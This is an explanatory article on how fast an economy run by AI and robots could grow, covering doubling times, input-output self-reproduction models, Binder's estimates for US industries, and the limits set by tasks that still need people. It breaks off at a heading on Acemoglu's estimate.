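# How fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow: returns to scale, learning curves and physical limits

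## Doubling time, and why human labour limits growth today

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. It has always depended on people, who run the machines and think of better ones. Under full automation, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do every task that production needs at a competitive cost. Growth would then no longer depend on people, and factories can build robots far faster than families can raise workers. Over the past few years, a handful of economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how fast such an economy could grow.

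Their answers are far higher than anything in the historical record. Damon Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), argues that physical output could double roughly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The phrase "industrial explosion" comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that describes a loop of automated factories building more and better automated factories. The literature is small and its parts are not fully independent. Binder works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supported *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu from the research institute Epoch AI. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with pointing them to one of their methods.

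### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the fraction by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output takes to double. For steady growth, it equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate. This formula is exact when growth compounds continuously, meaning that each addition to output immediately starts contributing to further growth.

| Growth rate, continuously compounded | Doubling time | 100 units after one year | 100 units after ten years |
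|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 103 | 135 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 135 | 2,000 |
| 69% | 1 year | 200 | 100,000 |
| 200% | 4 months | 740 | 49 billion |

Official statistics measure growth from one year to the next, which gives slightly different numbers from continuous compounding. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by 30%. That is a continuously compounded rate of 26%, which doubles output in about 2.6 years.

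The world economy is far from that line. The International Monetary Fund's October outlook put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. The forecast for the United States was 2.3%, which would take 30 years, and even India, the fastest-growing major economy at 7%, would need ten. US output grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Investment in the AI build-out and in software helped to lift the figure. But people still build and run whatever investors buy, and even at 4.3% a doubling would take more than 16 years.

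### Why extra machines need extra workers

Economists use "capital" for the machines, buildings, vehicles, robots and computers used in production, and "labour" for the work people do. If capital grows while the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the last. A common textbook formula, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use, gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3. With these weights and a fixed number of workers, doubling capital raises output by 23%, and multiplying capital by ten only doubles output.

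If anything, that formula overstates how much machines alone can add to output. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, report evidence that the true value is no higher than one. If it is lower, the shortage of workers limits output sooner. Machines also wear out in proportion to how many there are, so a country that only accumulated capital would eventually spend all its investment on replacements and stop growing.

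Rich countries already live fairly close to that point. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. They add little new capacity because another factory is a poor investment if nobody is free to staff it, not because they are impatient to consume.

Lasting growth has therefore come from a larger workforce and from ideas that let each worker do more. Trammell and Korinek estimate that such ideas have added about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. They explain that inventors have focused on saving labour because capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so saving the scarcer input is most profitable. People also produce the ideas, so labour limits both sources of growth. In the theory that Erdil and Besiroglu favour, long-run output growth stays close to population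 growth, which would cap it at around 3% a year. They allow that other theories, such as those that emphasise institutions, may explain part of the historical record.

### Machines that make machines

Full automation turns workers into something that factories can produce. Robots and computers are capital, so nothing is left in short supply on the labour side, and the simplest model of such an economy has only one input. Output equals *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *A* is output per unit of capital per year. Trammell and Korinek read *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of the capital wears out each year, then

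growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*.

In an economy run by AI and robots, capital has no diminishing returns. Doubling the capital doubles output, which can be used to build twice as much new capital, so growth continues at the same rate even without new ideas.

As a rough example, suppose a unit of capital produces half its own value each year and a tenth of it wears out. Forethought gives roughly that output ratio for American manufacturing in 2022, though with human staff. If all output is reinvested, the economy grows 40% a year and doubles in about 21 months. If half is reinvested, it grows 15% a year and doubles in 4.6 years. If only a fifth is reinvested, which is about today's share, it doesn't grow.

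In this example, automation makes fast growth possible, but reinvestment has to rise before it happens. Trammell and Korinek find arguments both ways on whether it would. The return on capital goes up, and income shifts from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But in some models, most of the capital belongs to retirees who would rather spend it. Binder expects rivalry between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. The formula gives a longer time, since halving *s* must at least double the doubling time. Some of the gap may be rounding in "roughly every year". The rest arises because the formula treats all goods as one good, while Binder works from input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other.

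Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result while keeping labour and capital as separate inputs. In their model, investment can buy AI workers as well as equipment. Since investment can expand both inputs, and doubling both doubles output, the economy behaves like the one-input model. Growth then passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes the cost of robot bodies.

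Robot bodies may be cheap as well. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the job of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. This payback time is not a doubling time, because the robot's price includes only a small charge for the use of the factory that made it and, as Forethought points out, doubling the number of robots quickly means building new factories too. *K* in the formula therefore has to include the factories, the power stations and everything else needed to make and run the robots.

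### Steady and accelerating growth

As long as *A* stays fixed, growth is exponential, meaning the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. If *A* rises, because robots become cheaper to make or work faster, the growth rate rises too and each doubling takes less time than the last. This is called accelerating or superexponential growth. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

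With a constant doubling time of one year, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) takes ten years. If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the same increase takes about four and a half years, and any number of doublings would fit within five years. No real economy can keep doubling indefinitely in this way, so anyone who projects accelerating growth also needs to explain what stops it.

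Researchers dispute whether growth has accelerated over the long run. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, found that the human economy has grown faster, on average, the larger it became. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that innovation drove growth before modern times as much as models of accelerating growth require, and sees less reason to expect another explosion. The one-equation model doesn't depend on either view. It would give fast growth even if all earlier growth had been perfectly steady, because machines replace human labour, the one input that people could not manufacture.

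### Physical output and GDP

"Output" can mean physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of machines, or it can mean gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up goods and services weighted by their prices. The two measures usually move together today, but they would diverge under full automation, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse while the prices of whatever people still did for one another would not.

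Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on human services. Factories then start producing a hundred times as many goods at a hundredth of the price, while the output and price of services stay the same. Total output has risen about 50-fold at the old prices but only about doubled at the new ones. A chained index, which updates the prices step by step as American statisticians do, gives about a tenfold rise. All three are defensible measures of the economy's real growth.

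Binder avoids the problem by forecasting physical output without converting it to GDP, on the grounds that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, so a yearly doubling of physical output does not mean 100% GDP growth. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by what statistical agencies would measure, provided the agencies sample often enough and count new products. A forecast of physical output can therefore come true even if a forecast of explosive growth by their definition fails.

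### How fast, for how long, and starting when

Arguments about explosive growth often confuse how fast it would be, how long it could last and when it would start, though the evidence on each is different. Production statistics help in estimating its speed, while limits on ores, sunlight and waste heat help in estimating how long it could last. The starting date depends mainly on progress in AI, how quickly firms adopt it and what governments allow.

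Binder treats the arrival date of AGI as a separate question. AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050, and a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with that uncertainty. Regulation is harder to classify, because strict enough rules could hold the growth rate down permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such rules one of the more serious reasons for doubt, although they think the rules would need lasting worldwide coordination.

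Rapid growth could greatly improve human welfare even if it lasted only a few years. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would take less than four years at one doubling a year and about 75 years at the present rate of world growth.

### Robots in late 2026, and the assumption of full automation

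Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The stock grew by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced retired ones. At 9% a year, the stock would take eight years to double again. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

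Robots are also still scarce compared with people. The world average is 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). South Korea, the leader, has about one for every nine. The numbers outside factories are smaller but rising faster. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, and nearly half were for transport and logistics.

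Industrial robot arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but they lacked sight and judgement, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. AI is now changing this. Language models can control robot arms and drones, and robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks are still much easier than maintaining a steel mill.

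Binder thinks the remaining obstacle is control, not hardware. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. An AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control this requires. The argument is reasonable, but the example only partly supports it, because people used remote manipulators only where nobody could be physically present. That may be because the operator still had to be paid, as Binder's account implies, or because working through a manipulator is slower than working in person. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks are so expensive to collect.

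The growth estimates therefore depend on the assumption of full automation. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder explicitly asks readers to suppose that free robots or AIs had replaced every worker. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the analysis shows such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The same assumption explains why respectable forecasts differ so widely. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, and objects that it in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, but caution against placing much confidence in that number.

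## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with today's methods

Under full automation, the one-good formula still needs a value for *A*, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. But no real machine builds itself. A lathe is mostly steel, the steel mill needs ore and electricity, and the power station needs turbines with parts cut on a lathe. Estimating how fast these industries could grow together requires tracing what each one needs from the others. Economists have had the theory and the first tables for this since the 1930s.

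### Goods made from other goods

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast an economy can expand when its goods are made "in the first place from each other". The economy has many processes, each of which turns some goods into others, and a plan specifies how much of each process to run. A plan expands only as fast as its slowest-growing good, because the next round of production needs all of them. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Activity analysis* defines a plan's expansion rate as the largest number λ for which the output of every good is at least λ times its input. The self-reproduction rate is the highest expansion rate that any plan can reach.

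At that rate, growth equals the return on investment. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, one number is both the growth factor and the interest factor, and any good that grows faster than the rest has a price of zero. *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (Vienneau, 2014) applies the result to robots that build robots. If wages are zero, the highest possible rate of profit equals the highest possible rate of growth. An estimate of how fast automated factories could copy themselves is therefore also an estimate of what investors could earn on them.

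The theory also shows that a slow-growing good holds back the whole economy only if other production depends on it. Suppose every robot needs a special alloy that can only be made from an existing stock of itself, and that this stock grows by at most 10% a year. The number of robots will then end up growing by at most 10% a year, however quickly factories can make the other parts. Vintage wine also grows slowly, but it doesn't limit growth because no factory needs it. *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution* (Szyld, 1985) studies economies in which some sectors do not depend on others, and finds that the conditions for steady growth depend partly on how fast groups of sectors would grow in isolation. In an economy where every sector depends on every other, no separate group of sectors sets the pace, and each sector slows the whole economy in proportion to how much capital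 it ties up.

### The material balance

The numbers come from Wassily Leontief's input-output tables. Each row of a table lists where an industry's products go, and each column lists what an industry buys. Dividing a column by the industry's output gives the inputs needed for one unit of output, which the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) describes as essentially a recipe. In 1945, according to Binder, Leontief used such recipes to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

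The recipe covers only what an industry uses up. A growth calculation also needs to know how much capital the industry must own and how quickly that capital wears out. If everyone reinvests everything and nobody trades with the outside, each good has three uses:

output = goods used up in production + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital.

With many industries, this becomes an equation between lists of numbers:

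*x* = *Ux* + *Wx* + *gCx*.

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. The matrix *U* records how much of each good an industry uses up per unit of its output, *C* how much of each good it must hold as capital, and *W* how much of that capital it must replace each year. The self-reproduction rate is the largest *g* for which the equation has a solution with no negative outputs. If the industries depend on one another, only one mix of industries can grow that fast.

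An example economy has two industries, machines and materials. Making a unit of machines uses up 0.1 units of machines (such as worn tools and spare parts) and 0.4 units of materials. Making a unit of materials uses up 0.05 units of machines and 0.2 units of materials. All capital consists of machines. Producing one unit a year requires a stock of 0.8 units of machines in the machine industry and 1.5 units in the materials industry, and 5% of this stock wears out each year.

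All materials are used up in making machines and more materials, so materials output must equal 0.4 times machine output plus 0.2 times itself. Materials output is therefore half of machine output. An economy that makes 100 machines a year also makes 50 units of materials. It needs 80 machines in its machine factories and 75 in its materials plants, 155 in total. A year's output is divided as follows.

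| Use | Machines | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Used up in making machines | 10 | 40 |
| Used up in making materials | 2.5 | 10 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 7.75 | 0 |
| New capital | 79.75 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

New capital of 79.75 on a stock of 155 is a growth rate of 0.51 a year, which doubles the economy in about 1.35 years. If materials plants need twice as much capital, the stock rises to 230, growth falls to 0.33 and doubling takes about 2.1 years, even though the machine factories are as productive as before. The hours that machines work are as important as the recipes. If every machine instead runs twice as many hours, the same output needs half the capital, so growth rises to 1.08 and the economy doubles in under eight months.

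### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder applies this balance to 398 American industries in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The recipes come from the 2017 tables of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, and the capital requirements come from the bureau's records of buildings and equipment. Those records leave out public property that companies depend on, so Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants to the capital of the industries that use them. This raises the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

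For factories, the calculation uses a Census Bureau survey to set four levels of machine use. The lowest is current operation. At "full production", plants keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle. At the "emergency" level, they run around the clock as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. The highest level is theoretical, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week.

| Machine use | Labour free | Robots and computing at central cost | At ten times that cost |
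|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

*Growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets.*

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the bottom two rows. Robots could change tools and service equipment faster than human crews, but cutting tools would still wear out and furnaces would still have to cool. The figures are based on machines wearing out at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower at the emergency level and about 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. Both reductions are small compared with the gap between the rows.

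Robots count as extra capital. A $30,000 robot working nearly all the time replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about ten cents' worth of robot. The AI that controls the robots and does the office work runs on eight-chip servers in data centres. Each server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second could match a human brain. At that rate, one server can replace 130 workers, which adds about five cents per dollar of yearly wages. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of the factories and power stations that production needs anyway, so the figures in the central column are only slightly below those in the free-labour column.

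Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate significantly, but in the table it cuts the rate by more than 40%. Even the slowest case, a rate of 0.33, is above Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, if measured GDP kept pace with physical output. A tenfold increase also covers the price of today's robots, since full-size humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. It covers less of the uncertainty about computing, because Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude. Replying to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, but did not expect them to stay that high for long.

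An economy growing this fast would look very unlike the present one.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six established industries in the table grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robots and data centres together make up less than 2%, so most of the work in a robot economy would be building things other than robots. In this calculation, factories sell everything they make to other factories, not to consumers.

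Binder's last two deductions double the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas, to allow for poorer deposits and costlier energy, and add average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. They reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.59 at the emergency level, and from 1.26 to 0.95 at 168 hours a week. Binder's final figures, 0.59 and 0.95, correspond to doubling times of about 14 and 9 months, and depend on plants running day and night. With today's level of machine use, the same deductions leave growth of 0.45, a doubling time of about a year and a half.

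The range also assumes that fossil fuels remain in use. Binder models an economy that runs entirely on solar panels with four-hour batteries and gets 0.45 at the emergency level before any delays. Nuclear power gives 0.50. An economy that gave up coal, oil and gas would therefore fall below the published range unless it ran its plants harder or its power became cheaper to build. All these figures assume that people consume nothing, so actual growth would be slower.

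To check whether the result holds outside the United States, Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a coarser table of 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which supports a doubling time of between one and two years. The range also suggests that the estimates are noisy, since French factories are very unlikely to be able to copy themselves 1.7 times as fast as German ones. Binder found no reliable data for China, which has the largest manufacturing sector, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour and less capital.

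### Other estimates

Forethought's note reaches a doubling time of about a year by two much rougher methods. One, which Binder suggested, compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake), so factories would need about two years to produce their own value. Continuous reinvestment would shorten this to about 17 months, before any allowance for wear. Forethought then adjusts for slow construction, human wages in the cost of new capital, day-and-night operation and better management by AI, and arrives at a year or less. The management adjustment, a factor of two to four, is a guess. The method also covers only the manufacturers' own capital, although they depend on power companies and mines that need far more capital for each dollar they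 produce. An input-output table includes these suppliers.

The other method starts from the robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Like Binder's six-week payback, this leaves out most of the cost of new factories. If companies normally spread a factory's cost over ten years but have to recover it in one because the number of robots must double that year, the factory adds ten times as much to the price of each robot. New factories also take a year or two to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would leave only weeks for construction.

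Both problems are smaller at a doubling time of around two years. The factory's part of the price then rises only fivefold, and a robot has almost five times as long to earn it back. Forethought therefore corrects the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to a year or less by assuming that AI removes the cost of human brainwork in building robots. It trusts this method less than the other. Its main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix gives a few years. Forethought adds that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. But those industries could draw on the rest of the economy for steel, electricity and workers, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

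The oldest estimate is also near a year and a half, but it depends on computer prices continuing to fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson took a standard growth model and let computers do human work. The model gives labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. It assumes that computer prices halve every two years and other technology improves by 1% a year. While people do the work, the economy grows 4.3% a year. Once machines do it, labour's weight passes to computers, growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human, with a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

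*The AI Industrial Explosion* lists this result among the estimates that agree with its own, but the agreement is largely a coincidence. Hanson's weights add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Such an economy cannot keep growing just by copying itself, and it grows quickly only because computers keep getting cheaper. Setting the price decline to zero in Hanson's formula gives growth of about 4.3% a year again, even with machines doing all the work. Binder instead assumes constant returns to scale and no technical progress. Hanson's result is also sensitive to the weights, since raising them by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. His model mainly shows that growth could be fast even with strongly diminishing returns, as long as technology keeps improving quickly.

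Trammell and Korinek do not try to measure *A*, so they do not estimate a doubling time. They do show why the assumption of constant returns matters. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, an economy with unchanging technology cannot grow indefinitely by adding machines. They expect this to slow growth only slightly for a long time, because less than 5% of income goes to natural resources. Binder's figures apply only while such limits are far off.

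That leaves Binder's calculation as the only detailed one.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

Measuring the recipes in dollars does little harm on its own. If the price of materials doubled in the two-industry example and every buyer paid the new price, several numbers in the recipes would change, but the same quantities would still flow between the same plants, and the growth rate would stay at 0.51.

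When a single heading covers goods that cannot replace one another, the calculation treats a forklift factory as if it could make chip-making equipment. Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, since their makers depend on a few very specialised machines with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to matter much, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. He also conceded that he had not examined the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. His reply is convincing for steady growth, when the industry has already reached the right size, but less informative about how long it would take to reach that size. Coarse headings can also lower the estimate, as they did for the United States, where 45 industries give 0.54 and 398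 give 0.61.

The capital data are a more serious concern. Economists have far better figures for what industries buy each year than for what they own. Kogelschatz, in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, remarks that capital tables are hardly available even for Germany. This matters little at ordinary growth rates. Kogelschatz quotes a formula from Brody in which an error in the recipes shifts the estimated growth rate about 30 times as much as an equal error in the capital table when growth is 3% a year. But the ratio is one divided by the growth rate, so at 60% a year it is less than two. Estimates of fast growth therefore depend heavily on the capital data. Binder's calculation has recipes for 398 industries but capital totals for only about 70 groups, and it gives every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output.

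The capital totals are also net of depreciation, so an old machine counts for a fraction of its original price. If it still works almost as well as a new one, the totals understate how much new equipment the same output would take. If the true requirement were one and a half times the recorded one, growth in the two-industry example would fall from 0.51 to 0.33. Binder points to an opposite error, which makes growth look too slow. Much of recorded depreciation reflects equipment becoming outdated, which would not happen if technology stood still, so the calculation replaces too much capital. It is hard to say which error is larger, and either could change the doubling time by months.

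Assuming fixed recipes is, on balance, cautious. Binder argues that methods designed around human workers and their wages suit a robot economy badly, so better ones would raise the growth rate. Von Neumann's theory supports this, because an economy that can choose among several processes can always keep using the old one, so adding alternatives never lowers the maximum growth rate. The assumption is not cautious for recipes that get worse as the economy expands, as mining does when the best ore runs out. Leontief's accurate steel forecast shows that recipes can hold steady for five years of ordinary growth, but it is weaker evidence for an economy in which machinery's share of output has risen sixteenfold.

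The assumption that robots can enter every job is the hardest to test with production data. Binder charges each industry for robots according to its wage bill, as if a $30,000 body could take over any physical job at human speed. A robot that works at a third of human speed in effect costs three times as much, which is well within the tenfold test. But slow robots would also leave the machines they tend standing idle, a loss the model does not count. If a robot economy used its equipment no better than people do now, it would lose much of the gain from running around the clock. And if robots could not do some essential job at all, people would have to do it, and no robot price in the model could account for that.

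## What happens if some tasks still need people

Making almost anything takes many tasks, and doing more of one rarely makes up for neglecting another. A building site with unlimited robot bricklayers still needs somebody to do the wiring. If robots can't do it, people must, and the number of people grows slowly. Once everyone who can wire a house is busy, adding more robot bricklayers doesn't increase the number of houses that get finished.

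Economists call tasks like the wiring weak links, and many expect them to keep AI from speeding up growth by much. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by the economist Charles Jones, cites computing as a precedent. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

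### How high the ceiling is

Suppose building a house takes 20 tasks of equal length, and a firm has 100 builders, five on each task. Robots then take over every task except wiring. If the 95 builders they replace leave, the firm finishes no more houses than before, because five people still do all the wiring. If the 95 retrain as electricians, 100 people do the wiring and the firm can build 20 times as many houses. In general, if a product needs its tasks in fixed proportions and a share *f* of the work still needs people, the same workforce can produce at most 1/*f* times as much as before.

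Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Customers might accept simpler wiring in a larger house, for example. An elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks, measures how easily they would do so. It is written σ and is zero when proportions are fixed. A standard formula combines the amounts of all the tasks, *X*, into total output *Y*:

*Y* = [average of *X*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is below one, the exponent on each task is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited quantity adds zero to the average. The human tasks alone then set a ceiling on output. If the people doing them get no extra help, the ceiling is (1/*f*)^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level. If all the freed workers join them, it is (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)) times that level. With one task in twenty left to people, the ceilings are as follows.

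| Elasticity σ | Ceiling if freed workers stop working | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 or more | none | none |

*Multiples of starting output, in an economy where people at first do every task.*

At an elasticity of 0.3, output starts to lag behind machine work well before it reaches the ceiling. If everyone moves to the tasks that still need people, 20 times as much machine work gives 20 times the output, but 100 times as much gives only 62 times. At an elasticity of one, the human tasks slow growth but don't cap it, and a thousandfold increase in machine work raises output about 820-fold.

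*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3. It cites a survey of past studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms that hand a task from workers to machines are also substituting capital for labour. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, which also fits an elasticity below one. But all this evidence comes from an economy in which people did much of the work, and it may be a poor guide to one with a hundred times as many machines.

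The choice of column matters as much as the choice of elasticity. Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. But they hold every other task fixed, so the former office workers do nothing. If those workers moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same formula would give a rise of 48%. If the machines used in other tasks also multiplied without limit, output would reach 3.2 times its starting level.

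Binder relies on this movement of workers. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold, the most cautious figure in the right-hand column, before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks people would probably have learned to automate the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is correct, but his timing for automation is a guess that a production table can't support.

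The 20-fold figure also depends on taking "one task in twenty" to mean a twentieth of the work people do now, as Binder does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did about 81% of the tasks in American business by 2023, so a twentieth of all tasks would be about a quarter of those people still do. With fixed proportions, output could then rise less than fourfold, or just under two doublings. Freed workers may also be slow at their new jobs. If the 95 retrained builders wired at half speed, the firm could build about ten times as many houses, instead of 20 times.

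Other changes would raise the ceiling. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, although inventors would have strong reasons to work on whichever task was limiting output. The model also omits tools that help people with a task without taking it over. A tool that let each electrician wire twice as many houses would double the ceiling.

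### Weak links in past growth

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. A barber cuts about as many heads a day as barbers did decades ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* includes a simulation in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth stays steady. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but they still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few they keep are essential and expensive. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth explodes only if machines can do every task.

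Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that American industries have always needed and to judge when machines took over each one. By this estimate, about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950. They then calculated how the economy would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken on no new tasks. At least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain, would not have happened.

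The reason is cost disease again. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and make up a smaller share of the economy, so each further improvement matters less. In the frozen economy, capital's share of income falls from the actual 42% to nearly zero.

The 87% estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1, the minimum loss falls to 57%. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The calculation could then no longer show that freezing automation mattered much. The draft also notes that its numbers may change. If the finding holds up, it supports the view that better machines do little while weak links remain, although the economy it describes kept removing those links.

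In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects faster growth only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

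Full automation turns their model into the one-input model *A* × *K*, with a rising *A*, so they agree with Binder about what would happen if machines could do everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* aptly calls the standard forecast of slow growth "a claim about technology rather than economics". The disagreement is over timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects robots to match a typical human worker at general labour around 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. On that view, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040. Its evidence is that AI systems can complete steadily longer tasks. Extending that trend to physical work is plausible but still an extrapolation.

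### Acemoglu's low estimate

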